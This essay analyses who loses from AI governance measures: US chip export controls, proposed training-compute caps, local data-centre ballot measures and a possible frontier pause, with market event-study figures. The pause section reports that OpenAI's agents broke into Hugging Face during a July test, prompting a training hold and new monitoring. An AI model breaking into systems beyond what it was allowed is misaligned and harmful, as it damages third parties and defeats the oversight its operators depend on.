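The main purpose of the export controls is national security and rivalry with China. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, announced the newest rule, it said it wants to keep sensitive American technology from uses that threaten the country's security (BIS 2026). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as half of a strategy to widen the gap in computing power. The other half is to build more computing power in America and partner countries.

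A safety cap would therefore have different losers. Under the export controls, Nvidia can still sell American buyers the chips it can't sell to China, and a worldwide cap would take that option away. A worldwide cap would also take computing power from American hyperscalers, which have much more influence in Washington than the Chinese companies that lose the most under the export controls. Politicians who want to keep chips from China may not want to limit American firms. So the record of the export controls probably understates both what chip makers would lose under a safety cap and how hard American companies would fight it.

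### What chip makers lost

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to sell in China under earlier export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there. Seven weeks later, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect that quarter, had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and had taken a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It expected to lose about $8.0 billion of sales in the following quarter.

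The $15.0 billion total of Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge and $10.5 billion of lost sales counts some of the loss twice. Suppose the chips and parts Nvidia wrote off were exactly what it needed to fill the lost orders. Without the licence requirement, it would have made $6.0 billion on those orders instead of losing $4.5 billion, so the requirement cost it $10.5 billion, including the charge. If filling the orders would have taken further spending, Nvidia saved that money and its loss was smaller.

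Nvidia sold few of the finished chips to other buyers. It later reported about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer outside China, which would bring the loss down to just under $9.9 billion. But customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than Nvidia could supply, so factory capacity that would have made H20s could, after a delay, make chips for them instead. Nvidia's lasting loss of profit was therefore probably well below its lost sales to China.

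Nvidia kept growing without those sales. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. If China would otherwise have bought $8 billion of chips that quarter, and Nvidia redirected none of that capacity, it would be losing about 6% of its potential sales. The loss would be about 9% using the 2025 estimate of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year while arguing against the controls.

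Some of these later losses would have occurred even if Washington had granted every licence. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20 and then discouraged companies from buying it.

AMD, whose MI308 chip came under the same requirement, took charges of about $800 million and told investors to expect about $1.5 billion less revenue in 2025. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, forecast in October 2025 that extending the controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms would cut its revenue by $600 million in its next financial year. The US government suspended that extension a month later, so the $600 million is not a measured loss. The effect on memory makers is harder to isolate, because memory that would have gone into an H20 can go into chips for other buyers.

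### Quotas for most of the world

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits for almost every country. The rule put the United States and 18 allies in Tier 1, where companies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in Tier 3 and could buy almost none. Tier 2 covered all other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

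Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) through 2027, enough for roughly 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to the White House's fact sheet, orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. A government that signed a security agreement could double its quota, and a vetted company could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

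Approved cloud operators had separate limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that each had to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An operator with a million chips could therefore place up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia.

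That is already more than Malaysia's whole quota. *How Much US Compute Is China Renting from the Cloud?* uses data from Epoch AI, a research group, to estimate that large US cloud companies hold the equivalent of about 16 million H100s. If all of these companies had been approved, they could have put about 1.1 million in a single Tier 2 country, over 20 times its quota. The rule would therefore have limited these countries' own data-centre companies much more than the computing power within their borders. Much of the loss would have been a transfer from local operators to American ones, along with a loss of control that mattered to governments but has no obvious price.

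Nvidia called the rule misguided and a threat to innovation. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, wrote that it would be among the most destructive ever for the American technology industry. Although Oracle is an American cloud company, it had reason to oppose the rule. It had fewer chips than Microsoft or Amazon, so 7% of its total was a small number, and it was planning a large expansion in Malaysia. Two European commissioners, Maroš Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen, argued that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Anthropic, which stood to gain if foreign rivals had fewer chips, supported the rule.

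On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The quotas never took effect, so any estimate of what Tier 2 countries would have lost is hypothetical.

### Licences in return for a share of revenue

The Trump administration then began selling exceptions to its limits on chip exports to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales there in return for licences. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more capable chip, for 25%.

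Whether Nvidia loses from such a deal depends on whether the alternative is unrestricted sales or a ban. Suppose an H200 sells for $34,000 and costs a quarter of that to make, in line with the company's overall gross margin of about 75%. Nvidia would make a gross profit of $25,500 on an unrestricted sale. If the price stays the same and the government takes 25% of it, Nvidia's gross profit falls by a third to $17,000, which is still more than the nothing it would make under a ban.

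Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. At $34,000 each, they would have brought in about $1.4 billion, including $340 million for the government. That total is about a sixth of what Nvidia had expected to lose on the H20 in one quarter.

### The November 2026 rule

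Chinese companies could also legally use restricted chips by renting them in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others, according to Grunewald. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Washington chose to permit this arrangement, and for good reasons.

It withdrew that permission on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but requires licences for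 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which the Diffusion Rule had put in Tier 2.

Losses in these countries appeared within weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the same firm, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The article values the trade involved at at least about $11 billion in 2026. That figure is for servers, and it probably overlaps with the $12.58 billion, which is for cloud services that companies sell using those servers.

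Neither figure measures final losses, because Nvidia can send an undelivered server to a customer in another country and a delayed contract may still go ahead. The owner of a half-built data centre in Malaysia has fewer options than Nvidia. Buyers in the five countries are exempt from the new licence requirement if they have American headquarters or an American parent company and meet reporting requirements, so some of the local operators' business will probably move to American firms.

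### What Chinese developers lost

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. That still seems to be largely the case. Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, an interview with a reporter at The Information, discusses why DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot have more money than computing power to spend it on.

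ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. In a second ChinaTalk article, a colleague estimated how much computing power Chinese users need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not share their results until both had finished, but the colleague concedes that the demand estimate involved a lot of guesswork. The American cloud companies' computing power, equal to 16 million H100s, is nearly six times as much.

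Rented chips are the least certain part of the total. *How Much US Compute Is China Renting from the Cloud?* estimates only that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI added up public allegations of smuggling and got almost 300,000 by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, the controls had made chips scarcer and riskier to obtain without cutting Chinese developers off, and the November rule threatens a large part of the computing power they still had.

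Huang's figure of $50 billion a year gives a rough upper estimate of the loss. At $34,000 for a chip and its share of the server, that would buy about 1.5 million H100-class chips a year, more than half of China's estimated total. The true loss is smaller because some of those chips would have replaced Chinese or rented ones. The estimate excludes whatever the developers would have built with the extra computing power.

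#### Did the controls speed up Chinese chip making?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years as local rivals took its customers. The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll* reports his warning of serious consequences for the American technology industry. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers have gained from weaker competition. According to ChinaTalk, domestic and rented chips together provide most of China's computing power.

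Supporters reply that China was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls began, and that its output has remained small. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its leading chip that year was roughly comparable to the H100, which was already three years old. Chinese firms also lacked enough high-bandwidth memory to finish all the chips they had processors for.

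Both sides could be right, because the United States restricts finished chips as well as the machines and memory needed to make them. Limits on finished chips give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, while limits on machines and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Market share reflects the first effect and production reflects the second, so neither shows how Chinese chip making would have developed without any controls. Limits on finished chips alone would probably have helped Chinese manufacturers.

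### Whether opposition changed the rules

Nvidia, Oracle and the EU all wanted the Diffusion Rule withdrawn. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS dropped it amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Because so many opponents wanted the same thing, we can't tell from the outcome alone which of them influenced the decision.

The change of government may have mattered more than any of them. Biden's officials published the rule in their last week and gave companies 120 days to prepare, which left the decision to a president who was already reversing many of their policies. The new administration also acted against Nvidia's wishes. In April 2025, a month before it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it imposed the H20 requirement, which cost Nvidia up to about $10 billion.

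Diplomacy helps to explain why the Trump administration dropped the chip quotas but restricted H20 sales to China. Trump was visiting the Gulf in the week the quota rule was withdrawn. In its results that month, Nvidia mentioned new partnerships to build AI data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both Tier 2 countries. Oracle was a partner in the Emirati project. Quotas of 50,000 chips would have been awkward for such projects. BIS gave two reasons for dropping the rule: the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries it had relegated to a second tier. In opposing the quotas, chip makers had the support of foreign governments, and their interests fitted the president's own plans. They were mostly alone in opposing the H20 restriction, since no ally was asking Washington to let China have the chip.

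The H20's return to the market in the summer of 2025 fits the same pattern. CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs* reports that Huang had criticised the restriction in public while saying that he trusted Trump. He later made his case to the president in person. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade agreement on Chinese magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped, though China's threat to withhold the magnets may have been enough on its own.

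The November 2026 rule came out when Nvidia was unusually weak. Huang resigned on 12 November, having admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive. Grunewald notes that American officials suspect her of spying for China. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. On the day Huang resigned, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, predicted that restrictions would come much faster without him, their main opponent. BIS released the rule three days later, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal.

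The timing supports that prediction only weakly. Officials could hardly have drafted such a complex rule in three days, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and were investigating Nvidia's sales to China, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. The scandal may have determined when the rule appeared and how strict it was, but there was strong pressure for a rule anyway.

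Betz (2026) recounts in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* that Huang was back in his job after 11 days. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and Morrison Foerster suggests focusing on the 12 million TPP threshold and how it combines linked data centres. If BIS relaxes those provisions and keeps the ones that industry does not contest, that will be better evidence of the chip makers' influence than anything in the record so far.

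## Caps on training runs and data-centre building

Export controls limit which countries can buy AI chips. A government could instead limit how much computation goes into training any one model, or how many data centres are built. Dozens of American towns have already restricted data centres, mostly for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI.

### How a training cap would work

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. Developers could keep running existing models but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to them. Chips outside monitored sites would be limited to the equivalent of 16 H100s. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be allowed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the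 treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up America's lead in AI.

The cap would protect the firms that own the best existing models, because those models could stay in use. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known training run as of July 2026. Under the treaty, xAI could keep selling it, while no newcomer could legally train a model with more than a five-hundredth of that compute. xAI's investors would lose the growth they expected, but they would fare better than investors in a startup that had not yet trained its first large model.

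*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments temporarily halt large training runs. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. Chips might have built-in limits on how much they can compute, or stop working without a valid licence. A global registry would record who owns the chips, and governments could set production quotas. These measures would cost chip makers more than a rule that applied only to developers, because chip makers would have to redesign their products and might have to make fewer.

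Proposed compute thresholds differ by orders of magnitude. In the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, outright bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a treaty proposal with a threshold of only 10^21 FLOP.

### Whom each threshold catches

The threshold determines which developers lose, as some well-known models illustrate. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 comes from Scher and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI.

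| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Highest threshold exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (built on DeepSeek-V3) | DeepSeek | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Seven were American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection. The others were France's Mistral, China's ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. A cap at 10^24 would also have covered DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main publishers of open-weight models. A cap at 10^26 would have covered only xAI and probably Anthropic at the time, leaving their Chinese rivals unaffected.

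OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it might fall on either side of 10^26. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes it as smaller than Grok 4. The best guide to newer models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, is the trend. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a cap at 10^26 would probably now constrain every frontier developer.

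A fixed threshold also catches more firms each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators who wanted to spare smaller developers would have to keep raising the threshold, but better training methods make a model of any given size more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could revise the threshold regularly, but developers near it would then have to plan without knowing which side they will be on. Those developers may be hard to identify even today. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers how much computation they used from test scores, and in its checks, those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

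The effect of a cap also depends on how far a developer's training runs exceed it. If training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 about 15 months after its release, but would need more than five and a half years to match Grok 4. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent developers from catching up even this slowly.

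The 16-chip limit would affect far more organisations than the training cap. It would require monitoring of all OpenAI's chips, which Epoch AI estimates had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. It would also apply to a university department with three eight-chip servers in one building. The department might have to move its servers or admit inspectors even if it trained nothing near the training cap.

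Chip makers and data-centre operators would lose whatever developers stopped spending on large runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a third of that went to training that a cap would forbid, Anthropic would save about $13 billion a year at that rate, and its suppliers would lose the same amount in revenue, unless it used the chips to serve more customers. Suppliers also have other customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

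### What researchers would lose

A cap might also stop researchers from inventing better training methods, because they need computing power to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, ranging from the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, to ways of splitting work across thousands of chips. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of computing operations (FLOP) in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

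About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under very tight limits, such as no more total computation than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or hardware no faster than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no training because they were quicker ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically.

The treaty's thresholds are looser than those limits. None of the experiments in Barnett's table reached 10^24 FLOP in total, and only 12 of the 36 innovations took more than 10^22, the level at which a run would need approval. Seven of the innovations came from universities, and only one of those took more than 10^22. So the cap itself would have restricted academic researchers very little.

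The treaty's research restrictions would hurt them much more, because they target this sort of work. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Those people would have to move to permitted topics and might have to be interviewed by inspectors. Barnett also co-wrote the treaty, and the finding that caps aren't enough supports the case for restricting research. But the table gives a figure for each paper, so a sceptic can check the finding.

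The study probably understates how much computing power researchers need, because it leaves out failed experiments and whatever companies keep secret. Transformer quotes an Epoch AI researcher as saying that the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. But researchers with less computing power would use it more carefully. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computing power, the amount used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap that would have hindered researchers little in the past could then hinder them a lot.

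### The votes of 3 November 2026

Limits on data-centre building are much further advanced than caps on training runs. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states and sided against data centres in 40 of them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters across the measures sided against data centres.

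The measures varied in strength. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, cites a breakdown by the election website Ballotpedia that includes five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Others changed zoning rules or only expressed an opinion. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, and four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

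The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. The vote was a weak endorsement of data centres, because the measure covered large projects of all kinds and would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor argued that the reviews would be too expensive for a small town.

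Some politicians want wider bans. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centres. A proposal in Ohio would hold a statewide vote on banning data centres that need 25 megawatts or more, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have pushed a bill to pause data-centre construction nationwide, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

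### Who loses when a town says no

Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, puts five technology companies' spending on American data centres at more than $700 billion in 2026. But a developer whose project is blocked loses less than the project's value, because it avoids the cost of building and can often build elsewhere.

| Project | Stated value | Status |
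|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (Oracle and OpenAI) | $165 billion | Under construction; environmental group challenged its well permits |
| Janesville, Wisconsin (Viridian Partners) | $8 billion | Proposed; would now need voters' approval |
| Festus, Missouri (CRG) | $6 billion | Council approved it; opponents sued |
| Harwood, North Dakota (Applied Digital) | $3 billion | Under construction |

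Suppose the Janesville campus would be worth $1 billion more than it cost to build, and losing the vote meant the developer had to build it a year later in another town. At a 10% discount rate, it would lose about $91 million, plus whatever it had spent on planning and permits. If the developer could find no other site, it would lose the full $1 billion.

**Landowners** near a blocked project lose the chance to sell farmland at industrial prices. In Harwood, the council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for the data centre. If only a few towns refuse, developers will find land elsewhere at much the same price, so landowners in other towns gain what these landowners lose. If hundreds refuse, sites with good power connections become scarce, and their owners can charge more. So can companies that already have data centres.

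**Building workers** have gained a great deal from the boom. Levy reports that national leaders of the building trades unions say their membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. President Trump calls the jobs "enormous", and Applied Digital cites job creation in Harwood, but neither gives a checkable figure. Most of the work is in construction and ends when the building is finished. Workers lose little from a local ban if the same contractor builds in the next county, but they would have few places to go under a national moratorium. This may be one reason unions lobby for data centres in Congress as well as in town halls.

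Towns may lose property tax when a project is blocked, and the amount depends on what the developer has negotiated. States often give up tax revenue to attract the same projects, so a blocked project can cost a state government much less than it costs the town. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection from Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Levy puts the cost at more than $1 billion a year. Both figures are upper limits, because Texas loses the tax only on data centres that companies would have built there without the exemption. Still, Trump's claim that the taxes paid are "enormous" leaves out the revenue that states give up.

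These losses have to be weighed against the harms that neighbours avoid, such as noise and pressure on the water supply. Mahoney notes that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and that residents of these communities, in cities such as Memphis, have fought pollution from them.

### Do the votes favour caps on dangerous AI?

The votes are poor evidence that people want to limit AI because it might be dangerous. An organiser who knocked on doors in Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Someone with these worries may be happy to use an AI model that runs on chips in another state.

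Polls have the same limitation. The McDowell News' *Data center politics* cites a Gallup survey in which about 71% of American adults opposed data centres in their own area. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data-centre construction. The Ohio question isn't limited to people's own neighbourhoods, but it is still about buildings.

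The rules these voters approved would also do little to reduce the risk. At the efficiency of OpenAI's computing fleet at the end of 2025, a data centre just under Ohio's 25-megawatt limit could hold the equivalent of about 22,000 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half. A developer could also link several such sites or train in a town without a ban.

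The industry could satisfy many of these voters without slowing AI. Some states are trying to make data centres pay for their own electricity supply and limit their water use. If opposition fades where such rules take effect, the votes were about local effects; otherwise there may be a broader cause, possibly including distrust of AI. For now, people who fear AI and people who fear higher bills can support the same moratorium, but the second group has less reason to support a cap on training.

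### Why well-funded losers were beaten

Under Olson's theory, a few rich companies usually have the advantage over a large public. In a small town the neighbours can have it instead, because they are few enough to organise and each has a lot at stake. Most of the people who would gain from another data centre are AI users and shareholders who live elsewhere and can't vote there. A technology company with no project in the town has little reason to pay for a campaign there, and one with a project may find it cheaper to build elsewhere.

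Ballot measures also let residents bypass officials who had already agreed to a project. In Harwood, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025, and a leading opponent says residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began in September (Rogelberg, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, 2026). Applied Digital says it holds far more public meetings than the law requires. In Festus, voters removed all four council members up for re-election after the council approved the $6 billion project, according to Development Docket's *Data Centers Are Now a Midterm Election Issue* (2026).

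Forty wins out of 41 probably overstates the opponents' strength. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which tend to reach the ballot in places where opposition is already strong. Money may also still matter. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that Harwood residents who wanted the measure say a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat. But this is only one case, and the measure was unusually mild, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign mattered.

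Developers have more ways to win at higher levels of government, where a single official can block a ban. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium, whereas three of the measures that passed in November were local moratoriums there. The veto alone doesn't prove that the industry persuaded Mills. A national ban would need either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Trump has said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big data centre.

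## A pause on frontier development: losses to firms and investors

No government has imposed a pause, so estimates of its cost must rely on forecasts and milder events. The mildest came in August 2026, when OpenAI put some of its own training on hold.

### OpenAI's two-week hold

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it planned to release next. It was tightening security after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

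OpenAI gave no dollar cost for the hold, but its overall spending gives an upper limit. Liu's report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), cites revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion for the three months to June. OpenAI was therefore spending about $19 billion a quarter, or $2.9 billion every two weeks. It wasted far less than that in two weeks of the hold, because it kept serving customers and running other experiments. If the stopped training made up a tenth of its spending and the chips stood idle throughout, it wasted about $290 million.

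Delay costs money too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next model would still arrive soon but the hold would affect later ones. At a 10% discount rate, delaying $10 billion of profit by two weeks costs only about $37 million. Losing customers to a rival could cost much more, but there is no sign that OpenAI lost any. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. The hold might still reduce sales of the later models.

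The monitoring that OpenAI added may cost more than the hold, because the monitoring is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that it uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored. If the chips were already fully used, they would now do about a sixth less of that work.

Liu also reports that some online commentators suspect safety could be an excuse for a training run that was going badly. If so, the run would have been late anyway, and the hold cost OpenAI little. Outsiders can't tell whether the run would have been late without the hold.

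### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a group of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe.

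The essay proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. It announced no halt to training, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation including speed limits on self-improving AI.

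Altman and Elon Musk backed the September essay within two days, so when markets opened on Monday 14 September, investors had to judge how likely a slowdown had become and how deep it might be.

### The next trading day as an event study

| Share | Change on 14 September | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.36% | Close |
| AMD | −4.4% | Close |
| Broadcom | −4.77% | Close |
| Micron | −5.25% | Close |
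| ASML | −7.25% | Close |
| Nasdaq index | −0.56% | Close |
| Amazon | about −1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | about +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | Morning |

The closing figures come from Zheng's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), and the morning figures from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). In Asia, shares in SK Hynix and Samsung, which make memory chips, fell by more than 6% and 4% respectively, and shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by 10% (ifeng, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026).

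Nvidia lost $176.6 billion of its roughly $5.26 trillion market value. Subtracting the market's return from Nvidia's, the cruder of MacKinlay's two methods, gives an abnormal return of −2.80%, or a loss of about $147 billion.

That figure could be too high or too low. If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as much as the market (β = 2), the abnormal loss is $118 billion. But Nvidia is part of the Nasdaq and pulled the index down. If it makes up 10% of the index, the other shares fell by just 0.25%, and Nvidia's abnormal loss is about $164 billion. Ordinary noise matters more than either correction. If Nvidia's shares are as noisy as the invented chip maker's, a fall of this size could be chance, so it doesn't prove that the essay had any effect.

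Other bad news may also have lowered share prices that day. Roytburg reports that oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected another rise in interest rates. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, which hurts fast-growing companies. But they should have hurt Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta too, and those three rose. Most of the companies that fell furthest sell equipment for data centres or chipmaking, which fits a fear of slower AI development better than a fear of higher rates. The evidence would be stronger with closing prices for the hyperscalers, whose shares had been slightly down before the American market opened.

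Zheng reports that Nvidia's shares fell 8.32% over the five trading days after 4 September, ending on the 14th, so they had already lost about 5% before investors could react to the essay. Some of that earlier fall may also reflect fears of a slowdown, since an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned the week before over the danger of AI. If so, the one-day estimate is too low. Or the shares may simply be volatile. On 27 August, Nvidia gained $441.5 billion in market value, two and a half times what it lost on 14 September, after forecasting revenue growth of about 70%.

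Measuring over a longer period would not settle the matter, because American share indexes were at seven-month lows by 19 November and a two-month loss would reflect much besides the essay. Anthropic went public that day and closed 17% above its offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were still eager to buy its shares, even though few companies have more to lose from a pause.

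### Why hyperscalers might gain

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and keep the income from the data centres they already have. Nvidia's revenue comes from their spending, so it would fall. Luria compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse building after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged.

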